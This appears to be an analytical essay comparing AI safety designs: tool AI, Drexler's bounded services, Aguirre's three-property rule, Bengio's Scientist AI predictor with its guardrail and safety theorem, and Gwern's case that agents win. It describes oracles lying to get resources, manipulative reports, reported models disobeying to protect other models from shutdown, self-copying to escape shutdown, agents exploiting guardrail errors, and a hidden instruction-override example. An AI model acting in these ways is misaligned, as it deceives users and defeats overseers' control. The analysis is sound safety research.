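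Good plans are hard to find even for solving a Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 years passed before anyone had a program that could solve every position in 20 moves or fewer. A planner that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it much more worrying than a route planner.

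An explanation of a system's recommendation may be no easier to check than the recommendation itself. If a player asks why Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted.

Scoring the explanations is also a problem. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner favours reports that turn out to be accurate. It could report that the patient will certainly die soon. If the patient believes this, despairs and dies by suicide, the report was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. If the planner instead favours reports that lead to good results, it will rank a false report that steers the patient to a better choice above a true one that doesn't.

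Both of these failures require a planner that chooses its report for the effects the report will have. Karnofsky's design separates planning from reporting, so the example doesn't refute it. The example does show that the actual program has to maintain this separation, and that someone has to write a routine that explains plans no person could have found. People can also test some plans they can't understand. A laboratory can make the protein and see how it folds, but a plan for reorganising an economy is harder to test.

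Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls guessing that experts were unconcerned about AI risk because they had something like the tool-agent distinction in mind. He gave up that explanation as he got to know the field. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning makes it hard to see how a system reached its answer. This counts against his assumption about scoring, because a trained network can output its next action directly, without producing a list of scored alternatives to print. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

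A later commenter, Eli, tried to design a planner that would meet the objections in Yudkowsky's reply. One part interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. A second generates many plans and simulates them, a third predicts how much the user would like each result, and a fourth lets the user explore the best plans in detail. The ranking deliberately ignores how likely the user is to *approve* a plan, since that would reward deception. Eli lists what is still missing, including a way to stop the planner from exploiting blind spots in its model of the user, so the difficulty remains but now lies in the evaluator.

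Karnofsky's proposal still holds for plans that people can understand or test. A person who decides whether to act on such a plan is a real check, and leaving out the code that would execute it sacrifices little besides speed. His forecast that tools should be the default picture of AGI has held up less well. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* reviews it alongside the opposite forecast by the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools. The first widely used chatbots were general and did little except answer questions, as Karnofsky expected, but developers have since given the same kind of model the means to act.

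### Services in place of a general agent

Karnofsky kept the general planner but removed its ability to act. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether general ability has to belong to a single system. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

A *service* delivers a bounded result, with bounded resources, in a bounded time. His main example is translation, which takes in one text and returns another. A superb translator might know a lot about psychology, history and geophysics, but if its developers train it for both quality and efficiency, it will use its computation on the text it is given. Suppose it has ten seconds for each text, and its score is the quality of the translation minus a penalty for the computing power used. Acquiring a second data centre would increase the penalty, and the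 new machines would arrive long after the ten seconds were up. Pursuing instrumental goals such as money, allies and survival would only hinder the translation.

Drexler draws this conclusion from Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. Drexler points out that the thesis also allows the machine's goal to be limited to completing the translation.

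The collection of services becomes general by covering more and more tasks, even though no single service is general. Some services coordinate others, and when a request arrives that no existing service can handle, another service develops one that can. Drexler counts this ability to develop new services on demand as general intelligence.

### How development could automate itself

In many accounts of superintelligence, a system repeatedly rewrites its own code and gets better at doing so each time. Drexler argues that the same acceleration could happen without such a system, because AI will gradually automate and speed up human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do.

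That research can be split into separate jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. One system could search for a better network, another could train it, and a third could test it. The resulting network might then help with the next round of research, but none of these systems would have to modify itself. Programs could already search for network designs in 2019, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

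The argument relies on separating learning from competence. Drexler imagines a human expert who takes a drug that prevents new long-term memories from forming. The expert can still solve hard problems, so using an ability doesn't require continuing to learn. This separation is easy in software because each released version can stay fixed. Developers can test a fixed version of a translation program before release, collect experience from many copies, and put what they learn into the next version. If the program changed itself during use, those tests could become invalid.

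Agents would still exist as products. A company might order an agent to drive a car or manage a warehouse, and the development services would build and test it for that job. Drexler doubts that anyone would gain much from a self-improving general agent, because the development services would already provide whatever made it attractive. He still sees danger, because the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent and could give criminals and armies new abilities.

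### Designing a drug in steps

Drexler argues that people can automate biomedical research without first defining human welfare for a machine. A chain of drug-design services, with invented numbers, illustrates why.

| Step | What the service returns | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | Ten proteins that may drive the disease, with the evidence for each | Biologists choose one |
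| Design molecules | 5,000 structures that should bind to the protein | Chemists set limits on cost and stability |
| Predict side effects | An estimate of toxicity for each structure | Chemists choose 20 to make |
| Plan the chemistry | A recipe for each of the 20 | Laboratory staff check the recipes and carry them out |
| Plan a trial | Doses, patient numbers and rules for stopping early | Doctors and regulators approve or refuse |

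None of these services has the goal of curing the disease. The molecule-design service is scored on how tightly its molecules fit the protein, and taking over a hospital would not improve the fit. The second step might still produce a harmful molecule, but it would have to get past a separate toxicity service, tests on cells and animals, and the people running the trial.

The chain also addresses Soares's doubts about complete plans for hard projects, because nobody tries to write one. If the first 20 molecules fail in a surprising way, the biologists rethink the problem and perhaps choose another protein. The chain still includes the step that Soares thought required a reasoner, but people do the reasoning.

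This is also the chain's main drawback. If each decision takes a week, five decisions take more than a month, however quickly the services run. A company whose rival has automated the decisions will want to do the same, and the obvious way is to add a service that reads the results and chooses the next step. Once that service can also redefine the problem and order experiments, it is close to a general agent for drug research.

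Yudkowsky's worry about persuasive reports also applies to a service that advises on such decisions. Drexler proposes to score advice by how well things would go *if* the client followed it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 but clients follow an honest description of it only half the time, while plan B is worth 6 and clients always follow it. An adviser scored on actual results would average 5 for A and 6 for B, so it recommends B, unless it can exaggerate A's merits enough that clients always follow it, which raises the score for A to 10. An adviser scored on results given acceptance would score 10 for A and 6 for B, so it recommends A and gains nothing by exaggerating. This remedy requires a good estimate of what each plan is worth. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour advisers whose messages are more appealing than they should be.

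### Ngo's objections

Ngo, who discussed these ideas with Drexler several times, called them important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical about many of the conclusions. His central objection is that powerful services are individually hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

The difficulty is greatest for the service that coordinates the others. To perform arbitrary tasks, it needs a broad understanding of the world and may have to plan over long periods. If it pursues goals of its own, it can use every other service to achieve them. A commenter replied on Drexler's behalf that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services. The disagreement then becomes an engineering question about how much performance developers lose by dividing up the coordination.

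Ngo also doubted that human decisions would remain meaningful. Drexler expects competition to push people to hand over tactical control in markets and on battlefields, where reaction time matters. He sees much less pressure in strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and people have time to weigh advice. The commenter compared this to a driver who follows nearly every Google Maps instruction but checks for closed roads. Ngo answered that if an AI does all the thinking of a chief executive and a person can only veto it, the AI is in effect the chief executive and the person is the board of directors. Boards do dismiss executives, so a veto gives the person some control, but much less than the drug company's biologists have when they choose the target.

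Time limits don't guarantee safety either. Ngo asked whether a service that could seize extra resources and use them to do its bounded task better would do so. The commenter agreed that it would, but hoped that no service could find a way to do this before its time ran out. That hope is likely to hold for a ten-second translation, but less likely to for a service that has a month and internet access.

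Finally, Ngo expected somebody to build general agents eventually, even if services came first. As a rough illustration, he argued that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the larger threat whenever the chance that people build them exceeds 10 per cent. Drexler's best answer is that a world full of capable services could defend itself against a rogue agent, but that depends on which services arrive first. Another commenter feared that dangerous services would come first, because a narrow technical problem-solver can increase risk, while reducing risk often takes broad judgement.

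### Language models and the services view

Language models soon posed a challenge for CAIS that neither man had foreseen, because a single model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He took the general models as support for a different form of the services view, in which developers use training and instructions to fit a general model to a particular job.

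He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. The models made general agents look easier to achieve than he had supposed, and he expected people to build them even though services had made them less valuable. He found it worrying that a model trained on human writing could readily play the part of a power-seeking agent.

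He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is better than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones. In 2025 he argued that people expect otherwise because every intelligence they had known before came from biological evolution, which selects for survival, whereas developers select AI systems for doing tasks. That difference is a good reason not to assume that a translation system has a survival drive, but it is less reassuring about a system that developers have selected for finishing long projects despite obstacles, because avoiding interruption helps with those.

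### Never all three at once

By the time general agents were on sale, the case for tools had become a case for deliberately leaving certain properties out of AI systems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argued for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" to emphasize that combination. He argues that developers should build systems with one or two of these properties, but not all three.

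The rule permits many kinds of system. AlphaFold is allowed because it is highly intelligent in Aguirre's sense but neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car can be autonomous and highly skilled if it only drives. A chatbot can be knowledgeable and general if it responds only when asked and leaves any action to people. The rule excludes a system that can take on almost any project, do it as well as an expert and complete it unsupervised. Such a system is also the most able to replace people, whereas the others mostly help them.

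Max Tegmark, another physicist and co-founder of the same institute, makes a similar case in terms of control. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them with particular goals. He argues that such tools could provide most of what people hope for from AI, including cures for diseases and fewer road deaths. If he is right, people would lose fairly little by giving up general agents. Someone who thinks the hardest scientific problems need a system that can pursue its own lines of inquiry for months would expect a much greater loss.

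Aguirre's three properties do not include strength of optimisation. The rule therefore allows a general planner that searches hard and prints its plans, because it has generality and intelligence but little autonomy. Yudkowsky regards such a system as dangerous, so the rule is most convincing to people who share Shah's view that a stated plan is considerably safer than an executed one.

Autonomy is also the easiest of the three to add later. In the 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, a system administrator said that he writes programs to answer questions and, once a program's answers have been reliable for a while, lets it act on them with as little human input as possible. He had learned from many errors how to do this safely, but the results still sometimes surprised him. A developer who follows Aguirre's rule at release may therefore sell a general, intelligent chatbot that a customer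 turns into an agent with a short script.

### One broad model or many narrow ones

All these proposals treat the fully general autonomous agent as optional and rely on people to set the larger aims. They disagree about what has to be narrow. Karnofsky would allow a single system with unlimited scope, as long as it only reports. Drexler would allow agents, provided that each has a bounded job. Aguirre would allow a wide scope only if the system is weak in one of the other two properties.

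The disagreement matters most when one broad model supplies many narrow services. Suppose a bank uses a general language model to answer questions about mortgages and lets it approve small changes to repayment dates unsupervised. On Drexler's later view, this is a good arrangement because the job is bounded. Under Aguirre's rule, the answer depends on whether generality is judged by the job or by the model. The job combines autonomy with skill in a narrow field, but the model could do many other tasks.

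A model trained only to translate cannot plan a burglary, whatever the prompt. A general model instructed to translate may still be able to plan one, and only its instructions, its further training and the software around it keep it on task. Drexler described the resulting focus on the task as flawed but bounded. The flaws matter little if the service can only return text to someone who will check it. They matter more if the model can change a bank account, and more still if the same model runs thousands of services and has the same flaw in each.

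## The view that a general system can predict without acting

Drexler wanted generality to come from many bounded services. Another proposal uses a single system with very broad knowledge but no goals. People give the system a statement, and it returns the probability that the statement is true, without choosing that number for the effect it will have.

Researchers call a question-answering AI an *oracle*. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered how to control one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe such work as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They would rather train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

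The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that earlier researchers had expected to train oracles by rewarding good predictions. An oracle trained that way could earn more reward in the long run by lying now, for instance to get people to build it more computers. It could also make the world easier to predict, which would be very easy without people in it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the smaller example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then plays badly.

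Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero to build his alternative, Scientist AI. The core of the design is a *predictor* that is broadly general and, if it works, highly capable. It has almost no autonomy and is optimised to explain data rather than choose actions.

Bengio blames the misbehaviour of current models on *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. He thinks it arises because models learn to imitate people, who want to survive, and because developers then reward them for pleasing people or reaching goals. As evidence for the role of imitation, he told interviewer Rob Wiblin that models have disobeyed instructions to protect other models from shutdown, which is hard to explain as a way of earning reward but is very human. The design tries to address imitation through the data and reward through the training objective.

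### Separating claims from facts

Bengio and colleagues propose rewriting the training text before training, a step they call *contextualisation*. Every source becomes one of two kinds of record. A *communication act* records that somebody said something, along with who, where and when. A *factual* record states something about the world directly.

For example, the Flat Earth Society states in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would record that the society stated this in 2025, which is true. The predictor would separately have to estimate whether the Earth is accelerating upward, using everything else it has learned. A greeting such as "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but the statement "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be either. Likewise, if a web page contains a hidden instruction telling the system to ignore its previous orders, the dataset would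 record that someone wrote those words.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualisation but no algorithm. The boundary between the two kinds of record also needs work. Their definition limits factual records to measurements, the output of programs and proven statements, yet their own example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which scientists inferred from many measurements. LawZero also counts "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. These examples won't mislead anyone, but a disputed finding about diet recorded the same way might. If a false claim enters the data as a fact, the predictor has to treat it as true and find an explanation for it.

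### Probabilities and explanations

The predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Training pushes Q towards the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs once one has taken all the data into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here Dₙ is the dataset of n records and P₀ is the *prior*, the probabilities before any data. The prior is meant to favour theories with short descriptions.

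An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from repeating what people say. Three websites claim that a supplement lowers blood pressure. Before reading them, the system gives the claim a probability of 50 per cent. Each site would make the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. If the three sites wrote independently, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³), or about 89 per cent. If they all copied one press release, they count as one source, and the probability rises only to 67 per cent. A language model trained to continue text would learn from all three pages to write that the supplement works.

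The full posterior covers every combination of statements, which is too many to calculate, so a neural network has to approximate it. An *explainer* helps by proposing intermediate statements. In the supplement example, it might propose "the sites copied a press release" and "the manufacturer pays the sites". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several such sets of statements. The system can also show these statements to the user as its reasoning.

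Whenever somebody in the data asserts x, the explainer must include "x is true" among its proposed statements. The predictor therefore has to estimate whether claims are true, even in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of people's assertions. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the best explanations, because one property of a compound can explain what hundreds of chemists report. They treat this as a premise to test by experiment. It seems more likely to hold for chemistry than for a celebrity's private life, where earlier gossip may explain most of the later gossip.

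An "honest" predictor, in the narrow sense used here, reports a probability that depends on its prior and its data, not on the effects its answer will have. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

### Withholding an answer

Users reach the predictor only through a scaffold, which passes on their questions and uses the same predictor as a *guardrail* to control what is released. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent. Before releasing that number, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm after release, so the user receives only the symbol `noprediction`.

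The guardrail compares *log-odds*, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). For a harmful event H, it calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | release the answer) − logit Q(H | withhold it),

and it withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that people choose. LawZero gives no figure for the harm if the scaffold withholds the answer. If it were 1 per cent, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and Δ would be about 3.7. If it were 29 per cent, because the user could easily find the procedure elsewhere, the odds would rise by only about 5 per cent, and a guardrail with any but a very low threshold would release the answer.

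The guardrail measures how much harm an answer adds, on the assumption that not answering is safe. That assumption usually holds for a question about toxins, but it may not when a doctor asks whether two drugs are dangerous together.

### Training that ignores consequences

The second part of the design concerns what may influence the predictor during training. Suppose savers trust the system and ask it whether a bank will fail this month. If it answers 10 per cent, most of them stay calm and the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If it answers 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Both answers are accurate. But if a developer scores answers against later events, the average squared error is 0.09 for the first answer and about 0.01 for the second. Training to reduce that error would therefore favour the second answer, which makes the bank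 far more likely to fail.

*Consequence-invariant* training removes this incentive. The predictor learns only from a fixed set of past records and is never rewarded or selected for what its answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' approval, and also choosing between saved versions of the predictor by how well they did after release. The predictor can still learn to answer "If we publish 99 per cent, will the bank fail?", because predicting an effect doesn't require a reward for causing it. If the bank does fail, that fact can enter a later dataset as an ordinary record.

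The rule applies within a training run, but developers also choose which designs to keep funding. If they keep those whose predictors did well with customers, they are selecting for consequences, though more slowly. To avoid this, an organisation would need to restrict its product decisions as well as its training code.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ, and so treats the rearranged futures alike. A training process is consequence-invariant if rearranging the futures in this way does not change the probability of any update.

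They illustrate this with a point that moves one step at a time, left or right, along a number line, where each published prediction affects the next step. Left and right are mirror images with equal prior probability. To steer the point to +5 from every position, a predictor would have to push it right from −3. By symmetry, it would also have to push the point left equally hard from +3, away from the target, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the point to +5 from every position. Such a predictor could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image.

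How much protection the definition gives therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They say that the formal condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour and that its exact relation to the plain rule about training signals remains to be studied.

### What the safety theorem proves

Even with no reward for steering, training might produce a harmful predictor by accident. The theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of this. It begins with a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server where people can't shut it down. A predictor Q is *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers anything:

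logit Pₙ(H | use Q with its guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H | never answer) > A_safe.

These probabilities come from the ideal posterior Pₙ, not from the unknown truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the definition may miss it.

Next, sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their *loss*, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

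probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These figures are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument's strength depends almost entirely on whether both quantities are small.

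Their argument that R_shell is small concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, and a harm that occurs only if it approves 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent, but the result in the example depends heavily on whether they are. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so one flaw can cause many errors. If 1 per cent of the predictors share a blind spot, such as failing to recognise that constant flattery harms lonely people, and this flaw produces all 10,000 errors, the fraction is 1 in 100. In the paper's appendix, they acknowledge that harmful predictors may not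 be rare if harmful errors line up with common ways for predictors to vary. Experiments would be needed to find out how often one flaw causes thousands of related errors.

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. Without any signal about consequences, training does not directly select for dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by coincidence if its gradients were correlated with danger.

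| Assumption | What it requires | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Serious harm takes many coordinated errors | One flaw that causes many errors together |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Gradients and similar signals don't happen to point towards danger | An accidental correlation |
| Training is consequence-invariant | No training signal depends on the effects of answers | Rewards from users, or choosing versions by their results after release |
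| The prior and the data are neutral | Nobody has arranged them so that the posterior itself steers events | Deliberate poisoning of the data |
| The guardrail would be adequate with a perfect predictor | All the answers it released would together add little risk | Many answers that are harmless one at a time |

The appendix gives a weaker result that doesn't depend on the first two assumptions. As computing power increases, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the trained system becomes safe in the limit if the guardrail would be adequate with a perfect predictor. This result doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that developers would have in practice.

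Researchers could test the rarity claim by training many predictors, comparing those with similar losses and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since the search might have missed them.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns goals that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power, and deliberate misuse. They also exclude the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, attacks through hostile questions, and deployments in which several predictors interact.

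LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), makes a broader claim than the paper does, concluding that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is a fair summary of the argument for the predictor alone, because moving closer to the posterior improves both. The whole system, however, does have a trade-off. A chemist with a legitimate reason to ask about the toxin also receives `noprediction`, and lowering α to prevent more harm would withhold more useful answers. The announcement does state most of the paper's exclusions.

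### Predictions that come true because someone publishes them

The bank example also raises a difficulty for the finished system. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to publish a probability q that remains correct after publication:

q = Q(y | x, publish q).

In the example, both 10 per cent and 99 per cent satisfy this equation, so accuracy doesn't determine which to publish. Their proposal is for the predictor to work out the effect of publishing each candidate, and for the scaffold to pick one by explicit criteria that people can audit. The scaffold might choose the self-consistent answer with less predicted harm, here 10 per cent. If no probability satisfies the equation, it can publish one that comes close.

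This moves the choice from the network's weights into code that people can read, which is an improvement, but somebody still has to make the choice. In the interview, Bengio mentions an election in which voters believe whatever the system predicts, so whichever candidate it names will win. Choosing the less harmful prediction is a sensible rule for banks, but in an election it would give whoever writes the scaffold extraordinary power over the result. Abstaining seems better there, though the formula for self-consistent answers doesn't require it.

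### Goals that arise by accident

Training for accuracy could, in principle, produce a network containing a goal-seeking process that predicts well only to serve its own goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either reveal its goals in the explainer's statements, where people can read them, or have to keep giving wrong answers to safety questions. Those wrong answers would have to follow a coordinated pattern, which is rare to begin with and increases the loss.

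The increase in loss depends on the share of safety questions in training. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 questions, and a predictor gets 1 in 100 of them badly wrong. Those errors would affect 1 in 100,000 training questions and hardly change the average loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore require safety questions to have a non-negligible weight in training, but they don't say how much weight is enough. If the weight is small, the argument depends mainly on the claim that dangerous patterns are rare.

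A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it has in some sense worked out internally. Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. Their predictor expresses its intermediate steps in ordinary language, but the network may contain information that those statements leave out. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which summarizes a talk by Bengio, says such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Withholding can be almost as bad in a guardrail, because a monitor that has internally detected a backdoor in some code, but gives it a low probability when asked, will let the code through.

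### Honest answers that are dangerous plans

A system without goals can still produce an answer that helps someone do harm. For example, the statement "these steps would disable the city's water supply" may be true, and Yudkowsky's objection to printed plans applies to it regardless of the system's goals. The guardrail is meant to address this by assessing the effect of releasing an answer separately from whether the answer is correct.

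The guardrail has an advantage over the softbot's list of constraints because people can describe a harm in ordinary language without defining every action that might cause it, though they still have to choose which harms to name. If a description has several plausible meanings, an honest predictor spreads its probability over them, which should make the guardrail more cautious.

Harm can also build up across answers. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, which is below the threshold. If the increases add up, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and would turn a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster into one of about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers may combine in this way and suggest a total risk budget for all the answers. Keeping to the budget would be harder if a user asked the 100 questions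 from 100 accounts.

### From design to working system

The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained predictor. Wiblin asked in the interview whether LawZero could soon train a rough version, and Bengio said that this was the plan, but that it would probably not satisfy all the conditions of the theorem. He said LawZero could train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion weights, or continue training an existing language model with the new data and objective. An existing model has already learned to imitate people, so the second method gives up the mathematical guarantees. Bengio thinks it could still show whether the training makes a model more honest without making it less capable.

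Bengio expects a full-sized Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model, since only the objective and the form of the data would change. Using it as a guardrail for another company's agent would add a cost. When LawZero launched with $30 million, he said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In the later interview, he thought a guardrail could run on less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. Both can be true if judging an action is easier than inventing it. That is plausible when an agent tries to delete a database, but less so when it writes code too complicated for anyone to follow.

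### Turning the predictor into an agent

Science needs experiments as well as predictions, and Bengio argues that a good predictor can estimate which experiment would be most informative. For example, an experiment can decide between two equally likely theories if they predict opposite results, but not if they predict the same one. Laboratory staff could then run the chosen experiment, as in the chain of drug-design services.

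Many customers want a system that does the work itself, and in the interview Bengio also said that the predictor can become a capable agent with the same kind of guarantees. For each possible action, the scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would choose what to do based on those estimates. Wiblin pointed out that critics had once objected that an oracle is too easy to convert into an agent in this way, but Bengio now regards the conversion as the next step in the research.

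The system Bengio describes is a general planner that uses the predictor as both its world model and its evaluator. An honest evaluator would be an advantage, but the safety theorem doesn't cover this arrangement, and LawZero describes such agents in its announcement as a subject of current research. Bengio said in the interview that he could reuse the same kind of mathematics, but the paper, which came out afterwards, doesn't contain a proof for this arrangement.

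A strong search can exploit the mistakes of the predictor that evaluates its options. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 actions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the predictor serving as its guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 of the harmful ones. On average, it approves one harmful action along with the 9,000 harmless ones. An agent that picked among these at random would almost never choose the harmful one. But if the agent picks the action with the best predicted result for the user, and that action is the harmful one, it will choose it every time. This can happen even though the predictor has no hidden goal and its errors aren't coordinated.

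Bengio offers two safeguards against this danger. The predictor would estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the system would reject any action the predictor is unsure about. Developers would also train the part that chooses actions in the same network as the guardrail, so that this part doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's weak points. The first safeguard fails when the predictor is confident but wrong. Experiments with small models could show whether the second works.

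Two simplifications in the paper also stop working once the system acts. The first is that the predictor doesn't need a definition of harm that withstands optimisation pressure, because nothing in its training optimises against the definition. An agent that searches for the best action the guardrail will allow does optimise against it, and Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand this would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The second is that the guardrail can rely on silence being safe. They note that an agent needs a cautious default action instead. Stopping may be the most harmful choice available to an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, so someone has to work out a safe fallback for each kind of task it might do.

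## The view that agents will win and must be made controllable

Bengio started with a predictor that doesn't act and now plans to build an agent on top of it. Gwern argues that most people who start with a tool will do the same. His economic reason is that having a person approve every step slows the system down. His technical reason is that a system learns and reasons better when it can choose actions. OpenAI builds agents and puts its effort into controlling them, while others think most of the control will come from the organisations that use them.

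### The person as the slowest step

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a process takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The part that didn't speed up sets a ceiling. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so no improvement to the program can make the trading more than twice as fast.

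Human approval takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI improves. Suppose a model takes 50 minutes to write a change to a program and a person takes 10 minutes to check it.

| Speed of the model | Model's time | Person's time | Total | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | 1.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 3 times |
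| 100 times faster | 0.5 min | 10 min | 10.5 min | 21 times |

A company might keep the check in the first row, but it has a strong reason to drop the check in the last row, even if the check still catches as many mistakes.

The person may also stop catching mistakes. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to spot blunders. Later, players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now mainly prepare the openings.

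Customers also tend to want a result more than advice. Someone who opens Google Maps wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. Shavit and colleagues make a similar point about radiology. A program that classifies scans makes a radiologist slightly more efficient, but one that also writes reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions could give the radiologist time for many more patients. Gwern concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

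Those who prefer tools can reply that mistakes matter as well as speed. A bad move in chess loses only one game, but mistakes elsewhere can do more damage. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches a $10,000 mistake once in 1,000 tasks. It prevents an average loss of $10 per task, so it is worth keeping. If the model improves and makes such mistakes only once in 10,000 tasks, the check prevents an average loss of just $1, and the company drops it. That may be reasonable if the company bears the loss itself. If customers or strangers bear most of it, the company may drop the check much too early. Making the company liable for the whole loss would give it a reason to count that loss when deciding.

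The argument also doesn't show that people will want *general* agents. A trading program may place orders without approval but have no power to do anything else. The economic argument therefore doesn't rule out Drexler's bounded agents, though they can still be hard to stop. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of how losses can mount before people work out what is wrong.

### Choosing what to learn from

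Gwern's less familiar, technical argument is that a system can learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest toxic dose of a compound to the nearest milligram, knowing only that it lies between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. Each test shows whether one dose is toxic. If the chemist fixes every dose in advance, about 1,000 tests are needed. If the chemist starts at 500 milligrams and then tries 250 or 750 depending on the result, ten tests are enough, because each one halves the remaining range. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

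He finds similar choices throughout machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. A training program can pick the examples the network will learn most from, and another program can pick the network's design. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games. A robot arm also has to learn to grip by trial and error, because recordings of random movements would contain almost no successful grips.

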